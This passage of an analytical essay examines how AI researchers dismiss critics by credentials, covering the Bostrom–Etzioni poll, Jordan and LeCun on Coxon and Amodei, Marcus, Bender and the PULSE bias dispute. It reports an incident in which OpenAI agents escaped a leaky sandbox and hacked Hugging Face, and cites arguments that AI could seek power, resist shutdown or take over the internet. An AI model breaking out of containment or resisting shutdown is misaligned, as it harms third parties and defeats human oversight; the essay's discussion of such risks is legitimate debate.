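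The poll is therefore very weak evidence of how many fellows were worried. Only the 20 who answered "never" ruled out a danger from superintelligence, and even they could have feared less capable systems. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60 might have agreed with Russell. The poll seems to have been reasonable on timing, though. All 80 fellows expected that no machine would fit Bostrom's definition within ten years, and none did when that period ended in March 2026. Six months later, Coxon still described superintelligence as something companies were racing towards. The 25-year period runs until 2041.

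Etzioni could still have been right if a danger more than 25 years away were no danger. Dafoe and Russell answered that by this logic people should ignore climate change. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made a more specific argument. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but estimated that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If that preparation takes 30 years and human-level AI arrives in 30, the work has to start now. A critic can dispute how long the preparation will take, but showing that human-level AI is 30 years away doesn't rebut the argument.

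Dafoe and Russell also said that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about the danger. He had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. This answers Etzioni's claim that few experts saw a threat, but it is weaker evidence of a fear of extinction than it may look. A researcher who gave a 14% chance to a moderately bad outcome and 1% to a catastrophe would count towards the majority. (Later surveys of researchers are much larger.)

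Dafoe and Russell's more basic complaint was that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's argument. Bostrom had written that the argument in his book did not depend on a breakthrough being close, so an opinion poll about dates could not refute it. They said the danger comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, because its behaviour may be unpredictable and the consequences irreversible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated this problem in 1960, and they thought nobody had solved it.

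They went on to accuse Etzioni of an ad hominem attack on Bostrom "under the pretext of disputing his survey results". This seems unfair to most of the article. Bostrom did use researchers' opinions as evidence about timing, so Etzioni was entitled to collect more of them. But Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response on 2 November 2016, he said that he should not have included the quotation and that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He maintained his article's main point, that scientists should assess claims about the risk with data, and said that his data were unique. He added that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that on the remaining disagreements "time will tell". He did not explain how the fellows' answers about timing could show what they thought about the threat.

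Dafoe and Russell also warned about practitioners' confidence. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Rutherford knew as well as anyone how hard it was to get useful energy from atoms, so the story is a good answer to Brooks's argument from experience. It is only one case, though, and eminent scientists have surely been right to dismiss many other ideas. Szilard was also a physicist, so his success gives little reason to trust philosophers' warnings.

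### Hinton, Bengio and the silence of the experts

In 2023 it became much harder to say that the people who feared AI had not built it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and began to speak publicly about AI's dangers. He and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, then signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. LeCun did not sign, and by June Fortune (2023) was describing him as the one "godfather of A.I." who disagreed.

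Someone who had already judged Bostrom's arguments for herself had little reason to change her mind when Hinton endorsed the warning. Such endorsements matter more to people who have to rely on experts. Before 2023, these people could reasonably have taken AI developers' silence as evidence against the danger.

The strength of that inference depends on whether the builders had considered the question. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, once made the same inference. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he recalls that he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had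 turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers were often the ones who didn't know the arguments.

If that is right, the experts' silence before 2023 was poor evidence that the danger wasn't real, because experts who had never examined the argument would have been silent whether or not it was sound. Krueger's account is one person's impression, and he shares the fear, so he may remember the weak replies better than the good ones. But his account fits the 2016 dispute, in which a leading researcher responded to a book about what superintelligence would do by asking when it would arrive.

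Some of the new signatories' reasons did not depend on their technical knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that Bengio expected major risks in perhaps five to ten years and said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. His expertise is relevant to the timing and to whether 1% is a sensible estimate, but it gives him no special authority on how much risk people should tolerate. That is a question for philosophers, governments and everyone an accident would affect. Krueger similarly asks readers to imagine a system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. He thinks many people would deploy it, and people can judge that claim without ever having trained a neural network.

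### "Many of them aren't really engineers"

Brooks's complaint persisted after the endorsements, but with a narrower idea of who counts as a builder. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at the French research institute Inria. On 4 October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the French newspaper Libération published an interview with Jordan, which appears in English as Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. The interviewer asked whether young researchers were really concerned about the threat Coxon had described.

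"Not among researchers," Jordan replied. The young people at these companies are surrounded by such talk, he said, and "many of them aren't really engineers". In his account, they come from philosophy, the humanities or other disciplines, are 25 and naive, and have never worked at a large company that develops real products for real people. He added that they know resigning will attract attention, and that they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options.

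Several of these remarks are easy to compare with Coxon's career. The details below come mainly from *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile, and Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

| Jordan on the young staff | Coxon |
|---|---|
| They come from philosophy, the humanities or other disciplines | He studied mathematics at Cambridge and won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
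| They don't do engineering work | He worked on pretraining; a former colleague said, "Jacob is building the brain" |
| They have never worked at large companies with real products | He spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, after a period modelling energy prices for a commodity trader |
| They already have their stock options | He left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested |
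| They know that resigning will attract attention | He announced it on an account with fewer than 100 followers, though well-connected people spread the post within minutes |
| They live among people who talk about such things | He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined London's rationalist community, which prizes rigorous reasoning and has long discussed AI |

Only the last description clearly fits. The one about money might partly fit, because Coxon could hold equity from his time at OpenAI. Jordan might also deny that pretraining is engineering as he uses the word. Journalists have not settled on a word for this work either. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) calls Coxon a researcher in the headline and an engineer in the first sentence.

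Jordan said "many", so one exception does not refute him, and his description does fit some people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who encouraged Coxon to speak out, studied philosophy at graduate school and worked on governance. But Joe Benton, one of Coxon's Olympiad teammates, had left Anthropic's safety team in August with a similar warning. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in September that the more senior the company's employees were, the more concerned they tended to be. Outsiders can't check this, but if Marks is right, youth and naivety don't explain the fear. Neither he nor Jordan gave figures for how many people at these companies hold each view. Such figures wouldn't settle whether the philosophers are wrong, since how to set a machine's goals is partly a philosophical question.

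Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, by contrast admired Coxon's courage but called talk of armageddon irresponsible. Although Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the matter, he rejected the warning without criticizing Coxon.

The Libération interviewer then asked about Hinton and Bengio, who are not naive 25-year-olds from the humanities. Jordan allowed that Bengio was "a little different", because he does practical work on safety, but complained that Hinton "has never created a company that offers real services for real people". This standard is much more demanding than the one Brooks used in 2017, when it was enough to work in AI. It would disqualify most professors of computer science, whatever they thought about extinction. Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, do run companies with millions of customers, but Jordan does not believe their warnings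 either, and described the two men as businessmen selling a technology.

Jordan also criticised an argument that he attributed to Hinton. In Jordan's account, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. We could then make as many copies as we liked and combine what they had learned, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said that none of these steps was credible. He has good reason to doubt that anyone has figured out the brain. But copying is already ordinary practice, since a trained neural network is a file of numbers and companies run many copies of one at once. A machine might also become more capable than people without working like a brain. It is doubtful whether combining what the copies learn would produce rapid and continuing growth. Jordan's knowledge of statistics and learning would be very useful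 on that question, and readers would have learned more from his reasons than from his opinion of Hinton's business experience.

More broadly, he thinks people should treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He argued in 2019 that the term "artificial intelligence" was misleading, and Schrepel, introducing a podcast with him in *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem* (2026), says Jordan has been telling the field for ten years that it is looking at the wrong thing. So his scepticism was not a reaction to Coxon. But his broader view fits poorly with his remarks about the staff. If AI is largely an economic and social matter, engineers need help from people trained in other subjects, and employing some of them is not a reason to criticise a company.

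### "Completely deluded"

LeCun cannot tell Hinton, Bengio or Amodei that they have never worked in AI, and over the years he has explained Amodei's warnings in several other ways. According to The Decoder, LeCun wrote while he was still chief AI scientist at Meta that Amodei was a "doomer" yet kept working on AGI. He could think of only two explanations, that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or that he had a "huge superiority complex" and was deluded about the power of current systems. In spring 2026, in remarks that Capacity quotes, LeCun said, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they stand to gain from exaggerating what their products can do. In the interview that Forlini published on 1 October, he said of Amodei, "I think he's completely deluded," and later called him crazy.

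The complaints about credentials and about motives came from different critics and concerned different people. Etzioni and Brooks objected to outsiders, while LeCun alleged dishonesty and delusion. Critics had reason to question a philosopher's technical knowledge and the financial interests of the head of a company preparing to sell shares. There is little evidence that critics switched complaints because Hinton and Bengio had made the one about credentials untenable. Jordan comes closest to having changed his argument, but even he kept the complaint about credentials and raised the standard of expertise he required.

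It is fair to ask whether AI companies profit from warnings of catastrophe, but the critics disagree on the answer. Jordan thinks they do. Once the companies are publicly traded, he said, they will be able to tell shareholders that they missed a target because they were busy saving humanity. LeCun told Forlini that "AI can kill us all" was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If LeCun is right, greed is a poor explanation of why Amodei keeps saying it. LeCun has a commercial interest of his own, so by the test he proposed for chief executives, readers should discount his word as well. He founded AMI Labs, which *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes as building "world models" for industry.

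Anyone can look up a person's degree or shareholding before deciding whether the person is right, but a critic who calls someone deluded has already decided that the belief is false, so the label is not a reason to reject it. LeCun's earlier choice between dishonesty and delusion also left out a third possibility. Someone may believe that AI is dangerous, expect others to build it anyway, and think it better for cautious people to be among the leaders. Coxon came to reject this argument, and said that even working on safety at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". The argument may be bad, but people can hold it sincerely without being deluded.

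Many of LeCun's other personal remarks were about effective altruism, a movement that has long taken an interest in AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said that its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". He noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist. Even if he is one, the connection could at most explain why he looked for this danger, and he could still be right that it exists.

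LeCun also thinks that the warnings do harm. He told Forlini that they were "incredibly destructive", and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. This is a serious argument for keeping quiet or speaking more carefully, but it depends on the warnings being false or greatly exaggerated. If the danger is real, frightening people can be justified, as it is when a doctor tells a patient about a tumour.

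LeCun's technical arguments are more useful. In the spring he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", but he needed to specify what kind of reasoning he meant, since AI systems had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad the year before. In October he discussed the OpenAI model's escape that July, in which agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people took this as a sign that machines were slipping out of control, but LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the sandboxes, or closed environments for testing software, "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI companies did not understand cybersecurity and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

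Jordan gave almost the same diagnosis. He said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get, but OpenAI had let its agents do anything and had encouraged them. He added that people who fear doom were delighted to turn this into a story about self-aware agents looking for a way to destroy humanity.

Readers can assess this explanation without knowing about LeCun's prizes or Jordan's opinion of philosophers, and the people who worry about AI accept much of it. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who named the companies' weak grasp of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". The explanation is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents woke up and rebelled, but a much weaker one to Dafoe and Russell, who did not expect machines to become malevolent. They worried about systems that pursue the objectives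 people give them in ways people did not foresee. Agents that break into another company while doing exactly what someone asked are a small example.

Preventable accidents still happen, and if LeCun is right that the companies' security is poor, further accidents are more likely. Jordan himself expects "other episodes". The two men are right not to worry about extinction only if the companies learn to contain their systems before those systems become much more powerful, or if the systems remain too weak to do anything people can't repair. LeCun and Jordan know a great deal about the prospects for more powerful systems, but whether the companies will learn in time depends on security, management and competition. Neither man has an obvious advantage over a well-informed outsider on those subjects.

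In September, Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). This prediction will be hard to score, because if nothing of the kind happens by September 2027, he can say that the safeguards worked. LeCun could still say how likely he thinks such a takeover is if the companies carry on as they are, and why, which would be more informative than calling Amodei deluded.

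## Linguists, cognitive scientists and ethicists who criticise AI

People who think AI is overrated or already does serious harm also face the credentials objection. Gary Marcus considered AI much weaker than its admirers believed, and LeCun dismissed him as an outsider to the field. LeCun has since called Amodei deluded for fearing that AI is too powerful.

### "Not an AI person"

Yann LeCun questioned Gary Marcus's credentials in September 2022, when LeCun was still at Meta, in the ZDNET interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. LeCun had recently posted a plan for reaching human-level AI and was discussing rival ideas that he thought misdirected. One was to add symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, to neural networks. He associated this idea with Marcus, who "is not an AI person, by the way, he is a psychologist". LeCun praised Marcus's experimental psychology but said that Marcus had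 never contributed anything to AI or written a peer-reviewed paper on it.

The claim about papers was false. ZDNET added a list of five peer-reviewed articles that Marcus had supplied, two of them in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In his reply, *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) pointed out that he had written many of his AI articles with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist in LeCun's own department at New York University. He considered a 1998 paper his most important work on AI. It reported experiments with neural networks and anticipated their poor performance on cases unlike those they learned from, a problem that still occupied researchers. The paper could be classed as psychology because it appeared in *Cognitive Psychology*, or as AI because of its experiments.

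Marcus had also run companies that built technology. He co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI with Rodney Brooks.

Whether Marcus had "contributed" anything is harder to settle, because it depends on what counts as a contribution. LeCun described his standard earlier in the interview, while complaining about Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, who accuses him of not crediting earlier work. LeCun said that having an idea is easy, and that the hard part is getting it to work on a toy problem, then on a real one, then explaining why it works and deploying it. Someone with that standard could sincerely think Marcus had contributed little, but LeCun's own plan would not have met it either. He called the plan a position paper, and compared it to telling people they need a rocket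 to reach the moon without being able to give details of how to build one.

It annoyed Marcus at least as much that he agreed with most of the interview. In a 2018 paper he had argued that deep learning was one tool among many and needed others beside it, and LeCun had called the paper "mostly wrong". Now LeCun was saying that current methods were "necessary but not sufficient". Marcus printed their statements side by side. The closest match is Marcus's 2012 remark that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon, an image LeCun also used in 2022. Other pairs are much looser. Marcus matched LeCun's remark that reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) will never be enough with a sentence of his own about whether such systems acquire concepts, which is a different point. LeCun also told ZDNET that he had been saying for seven or eight years that the usual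 training methods were insufficient, which would mean he said so before the 2018 paper.

They did still disagree about how to fix the problem:

| Question | Marcus | LeCun in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it enough to make neural networks bigger? | No | No, though it is necessary |
| Should AI use explicit symbols? | Yes, alongside neural networks | It must reason, but perhaps without them |
| How much should designers build in? | A lot, as evolution did in animals | Basic drives, with most knowledge learned by observation |

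Marcus had a good argument about innate structure. LeCun is famous for convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Marcus called it a great irony that LeCun's greatest contribution to AI was itself innate structure. Readers can evaluate that argument without knowing whether a psychologist made it.

ZDNET interviewed Marcus the following month, and Hi-Network's *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022) reproduces part of the conversation. The interviewer apologised for not having checked the claim about Marcus's papers. Marcus was forgiving, saying that an authority says something "and you just believe it", and "he's Yann LeCun". LeCun's credentials had helped get a false statement about Marcus's credentials published.

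LeCun's and Marcus's views on language models later came closer still. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which LeCun said the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". By then his company had raised over $1 billion to build world models, which predict the results of actions and so can be used for planning. When LeCun left Meta, Marcus took his side in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, but with "a huge technical asterisk", and doubted that the new company would succeed. Marcus told *Communications of the ACM* that he prefers to explore combining something fast and automatic, like a language model, with the slower, deliberate reasoning of classical AI.

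LeCun and Marcus kept arguing about credit. LeCun asked on LinkedIn which of Marcus's ideas he had supposedly adopted, and Marcus replied in *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun* that he had many in mind.

Marcus and LeCun could both be underestimating language models, despite their agreement. The models have repeatedly done things that Marcus gave as examples of their limits, as when GPT-4 solved the trophy problem. But LeCun, a Turing Award winner, reached nearly the same view of scaling as Marcus, a psychologist. Knowing in 2022 that Marcus was "not an AI person" would therefore have helped a reader very little in judging whether an expert could hold his view.

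### A linguist in machine-learning land

Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, is harder to assign to one field. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) describes a program she wrote as a student to analyse the grammar of a Bantu language. She took a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2000, worked for a start-up that built grammars in software, and in 2005 launched Washington's master's programme in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. EPIC's *Emily M. Bender* also lists her as an adjunct professor of computer science and engineering. In 2024 she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading professional body in the field.

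Even so, according to TIME, she does not consider herself an AI researcher. In 2022 someone asked her whether ever larger models would end up overfitting, which means matching their training examples so closely that they do badly on new ones. She answered that designing machine-learning models was not her specialty, "so maybe I'm not the right person to ask", and then offered a tentative explanation (Lynch 2022, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*). Her answer meets the standard Ballantyne sets for experts at the edge of their field.

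Bender is much less tentative about language. In the slides for her talk *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, she calls herself "a linguist living in machine-learning land". By her account, researchers there want the computer to learn directly from data and think it better never to look at the data themselves. She says they also undervalue people who know the subject, the "expensive" people the machine is supposed to replace. While reviewing papers, she often thought that the authors "don't know the first thing about how language works".

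Bender also raised the credentials objection, against machine-learning researchers, but she attached a specific complaint to it. Many papers drew conclusions about language in general without naming the language studied, which everyone knew was English. At a conference in 2019, she repeatedly asked what language the work was on. Naming the language is now known as the Bender Rule, and researchers can follow it without taking a course in linguistics.

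Her best-known argument concerns what a language model can learn from text. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, such as strings of words, and I is the set of intents, the things speakers want to convey about something outside language. Each pair in M joins an expression to an intent. A system that learns only to predict text is given the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn meaning. They illustrated this with a very clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns to predict one islander's replies and begins to impersonate her. When the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear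 or a stick.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which described a language model as stitching words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". It also warned about the models' energy use, their biases and the huge collections of text they were trained on, which nobody had properly examined.

Christopher Manning, who disagrees with Bender about meaning, is a professor of linguistics as well as computer science at Stanford. He considers her account narrow, and thinks that a description of the contexts in which a word appears can be a description of its meaning. On his view, a system that reads billions of words has plenty of meaning to learn from. Weil notes that Manning is a partner in a fund that invests in AI, whereas Bender has no financial stake. That might be a reason to discount his opinion on whether companies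 should slow down, but it has little bearing on what words mean. Bender calls it "obvious" in her slides that language models do not understand, but anyone who defers to linguists on this will find that she and Manning disagree.

Published criticism of Bender or her co-authors for lacking technical competence is hard to find. One example is Jerry Lawson's (2025) review of *The AI Con*, a book Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Writing for LLRX, a website about law and technology, Lawson listed a "relative lack of technical sophistication" among the book's three main weaknesses. But a reviewer in Inside Story called Bender and Hanna "highly qualified" to write it. Both reviewers could be right, since writers can know much more than they put in a popular book.

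A reviewer at Scroll.in rejected the demand for technical detail altogether, arguing that readers can see that AI can undermine fair work without being able to explain backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors. That is right about many of the harms. Someone can find out whether a company replaced its translators, and on what terms, without technical knowledge. But critics of AI also say that the systems cannot do the work properly, and the technical details matter for that claim.

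Google first approved the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, then told its employees to withdraw it or take their names off. Gebru asked what exactly Google objected to, and lost her job in December 2020. Her colleague and co-author Margaret Mitchell lost hers in February 2021. An employer that can stop its staff from publishing has the kind of power that gatekeeping requires. As Bender tells it, though, the dispute was about the paper and how Google treated its staff, not the authors' qualifications.

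### Critics who named an error

Several people have disputed specific technical claims of Bender's. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"*, endorsed most of the paper and told people to read it. The paper's title asks whether language models can be too big, but Goldberg argued that none of its concerns was really about size. Energy use depends on how much computing a model needs, and one of the largest models the paper listed needed less than some smaller ones. A small model can also learn from bad data and produce racist text. Goldberg feared that readers would conclude that small models were safe.

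Gebru replied that by size she and her co-authors also meant the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that they had shown only that a large amount of data does not guarantee quality, not that there can be too much. Another reader objected that size matters for understanding how a model works. If a model with only 100 adjustable numbers could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could probably work out what it was doing. This is a good reply to Goldberg's statement that size has "nothing to do with it", but it does not address his point about bias and bad data.

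Goldberg also thought the paper took a political position without admitting it, by assuming that models should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be. He pointed out that a system has to know slurs to filter them. Some readers protested that the paper listed risks and did not prescribe cleaning up models in this way. He then added a note acknowledging that the paper could be read that way, without anyone first having to establish who was a real expert.

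Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, is far harsher and just as specific. Gyges points out that the argument about meaning applies to systems that see only text, but leading models since GPT-4 have also learned from images. Bender and Koller themselves allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with some link to the world, such as computer code accompanied by tests that show whether it works. Developers now train models on very large amounts of exactly this kind of feedback. Gyges also cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail by arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laying the laptop on top.

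Gyges also claims both that experience has shown Bender and Koller's argument to be false and that no observation could ever do so, because the conclusion follows from their definition of meaning. These claims do not fit together very well, but they are easier to reconcile if the argument is divided into a definition and a prediction. Experiments cannot refute the definition. If meaning requires an intent about something outside language, a system that has only language has no meaning in that sense. The prediction that such a system could not give useful help with a catapult could be tested, and it failed. Bender can still say that the instructions get their meaning from the person who reads them. That reply would do little to satisfy a philosopher of language who disagrees with her definition, but the instructions can help the islander facing the bear whether or not she is right.

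Some of the harms that concern Bender depend on language models working well. As Gyges points out, a government can use the models to watch ethnic minorities only if they are good at it, and students can hand in AI-written essays only because the essays are often passable. A critic who insists that the systems are useless makes these dangers harder to explain.

*Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, a review of *The AI Con* in The India Forum, raises another technical objection. The reviewer grants that the critique of understanding has some merit, but says that models could not respond sensibly to long inputs just by memorising their training text and repeating parts of it. This is a sound objection to the popular image of a parrot, but a weaker one to the 2021 definition, in which the system combines pieces of language by probability and so can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

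### The ranking of disciplines

Bender thinks the trouble goes beyond individual reviewers, and blames "hierarchies of knowledge" in which technical subjects rank above the rest. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture to humanities scholars, Bender (2026) argued that computer scientists treat their own expertise as general and everyone else's as belonging to a particular "domain". In her view, knowing how to automate things is a kind of expertise like any other.

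One of the works she cites for this ranking, *You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021), surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities. The researchers could read the full syllabus for only 84, because 167 syllabuses were not freely available online and three were not in English. Computer science departments taught 83 of the courses, more than any other kind of department, but the humanities, social sciences and professional schools together taught about 52%, against 44% for computer science, engineering and mathematics.

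They found that the courses mostly kept disciplines separate. Only five of the 254 courses allowed for teaching across disciplines or had entry requirements that let students from different subjects take them together. Just one mentioned that disciplines use different methods, and none discussed the limits of its own methods. Courses in the humanities and social sciences rarely assigned books by computer scientists, while computer science courses favoured authors with a background or post in computing.

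Raji and colleagues include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the books by such authors, which groups him with the computer scientists. Critics of the extinction warnings instead treat him as a philosopher who has strayed into AI.

The contempt was mutual. Some humanities courses taught that quantitative methods leave out too much of the truth about a harm, and many computing courses treated ethics as a set of technical problems. Raji and colleagues focus on computer science because it has far more power over what people build. They criticise it for producing "ethical unicorns", technologists who pick up a little social awareness and then expect to solve social problems on their own. In their view, computer scientists increasingly claim social expertise that they don't have in any depth. This is also a credentials objection, and a fairly reasonable one, because the proposed remedy is to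 work with people who have the missing knowledge.

The syllabuses are stronger evidence that disciplines are separated than that they are ranked, because two departments that never read each other's books may each think itself superior. For the ranking, Raji and colleagues rely on other research, including an older study in which 168 academics sorted 36 disciplines. The sorting produced a scale from "hard" to "soft" and another from "pure" to "applied", and computer science came out as hard and applied. Raji and colleagues hypothesise that these labels carry judgments about which subjects are rigorous and economically useful. This seems plausible, since academics sometimes call a colleague's work "soft" as a criticism, but counting courses cannot confirm it.

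### Prejudice or a real gap in knowledge?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named the wrong that Bender and Raji have in mind "testimonial injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. It occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. An honest mistake about the speaker's competence does not count. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a black defendant who is telling the truth. Fricker was mostly concerned with prejudice about race, gender and other social identities, but she allowed that prejudice against a research method could also cause testimonial injustice, for instance if a journal's referees dogmatically distrusted everyone who used that method.

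Such a wrong also harms the listener. If a linguist deserves an expert's likelihood ratio on a question about language models, but a listener who looks down on linguists gives her only an outsider's, his estimate will be worse than it could have been.

The rival explanation is that listeners are responding to real gaps in knowledge. Bender acknowledged one when she answered the question about overfitting. A listener is right to give her word less weight on how to design a model than on syntax.

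If listeners trust a critic less because of gaps in the critic's knowledge, the loss of trust should depend on the question, so that an engineer loses credibility on the nature of meaning just as a linguist does on network design. It should also shrink when listeners learn that the critic has done relevant work. If the cause is prejudice, the loss of trust should stay much the same whatever the question, even after listeners see evidence of competence. Researchers could test this by attributing the same technical criticism to either a linguist or a computer scientist, and telling some participants about the critic's publications on the subject. They could also vary the critic's apparent gender. A difference in credibility between a man and a woman with identical training and posts would be especially hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

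Personal rivalry explains LeCun's dismissal of Marcus's record in AI at least as well as prejudice against psychologists does. The two had been arguing for years when LeCun made the remark in an interview. He got the record wrong and, according to Marcus, never apologised in public. But in the same interview he spoke well of Marcus's work in psychology, and he was almost as rude about Schmidhuber, whom nobody regards as an outsider to AI.

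Journalists, American officials and the United Nations have sought Bender's views, so she does not seem to lack credibility in general, though she may have less of it inside the industry. A former Google employee told Weil that almost every senior woman in computer science has a reputation as "a problem". This is one person's testimony, and it concerns being thought difficult more than being thought ignorant, but such a reputation could easily make colleagues less willing to listen.

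Prejudice against a discipline can also disadvantage people indirectly. Raji and colleagues note that women, queer scholars and scholars from ethnic minorities who work on technology more often come from outside computing. A manager who discounts everyone without a computing degree will therefore discount a larger share of them, even if he has no prejudice about gender or race. Whether that is unjust depends on what he wants advice about. The degree is relevant to designing a chip, but if he wants to know how a system treats the people it classifies, he may be ignoring those who know most.

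The idea that objections to credentials reflect real gaps in critics' technical training is weakest when the critic has that training, as Gebru did when she argued with LeCun about biased AI systems in 2020.

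## The same objection turned on machine-learning researchers

When Timnit Gebru argued with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in June 2020, she and others told him that scholars had studied bias in AI for years and that he should listen to them. Gebru was then technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. She and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab had found that commercial facial recognition was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

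### The photograph of Obama

The quarrel began with PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. A blurred picture does not contain enough information to recover the original, so PULSE invents a face. It searches the faces that Nvidia's StyleGAN can generate for one that would match the blurred picture if it were blurred too. On 20 June a Twitter user posted a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama that PULSE had turned into a picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) describes similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Duke researchers had not noticed the problem before outsiders began to use the program.

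LeCun tweeted the next day that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". StyleGAN had learned from mainly photographs of white people. He wrote that exactly the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

Gebru replied that she was "sick of this framing", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*. She wrote that many scholars had tried to explain that the harms of machine learning do not all come from biased data sets, but people would not learn from them because "they assume they're experts in everything".

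### Data or algorithm?

LeCun had good evidence that the data mattered. The Duke researchers' revised paper cited a study of artificially generated faces, of which 72.6% were white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% black. A program that chooses from these faces will often choose a white one, even if its method of choosing is sound.

But the artist Mario Klingemann then used the same StyleGAN model on the same blurred picture of Obama and got more varied faces, more of them non-white, by starting the search from several random places. Since the data had not changed, the difference must have come from the search. Klingemann told The Verge that millions of faces probably fit the same pixels and all are equally "correct". He also warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples, and that warning applies to his own pictures. They show that the search can affect the result, but not how much of the bias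 it caused.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. If 73% of the faces that fit a blurred picture are white, and the search always settles on the most common type, every result will be white. Yoav Goldberg, who criticised the "Stochastic Parrots" paper the following year, wrote in a reply to LeCun collected by The Gradient that researchers had repeatedly shown that systems amplify small biases in their data.

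Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed to the formula that a system uses to measure its errors during training. He argued that if a system trained on the whole American population minimised squared errors, almost everyone would look white, but if it minimised absolute errors, more people might look black. He was right that this choice can change the output without any change in the data, but in a simple case minimising squared errors produces the darker face. Suppose 80 out of 100 matching faces have a skin brightness of 200 and the other 20 have a brightness of 100. The single guess with the smallest squared error is the mean, 180. The guess with the smallest absolute error is the median, 200, which would be the same without the 20 darker faces.

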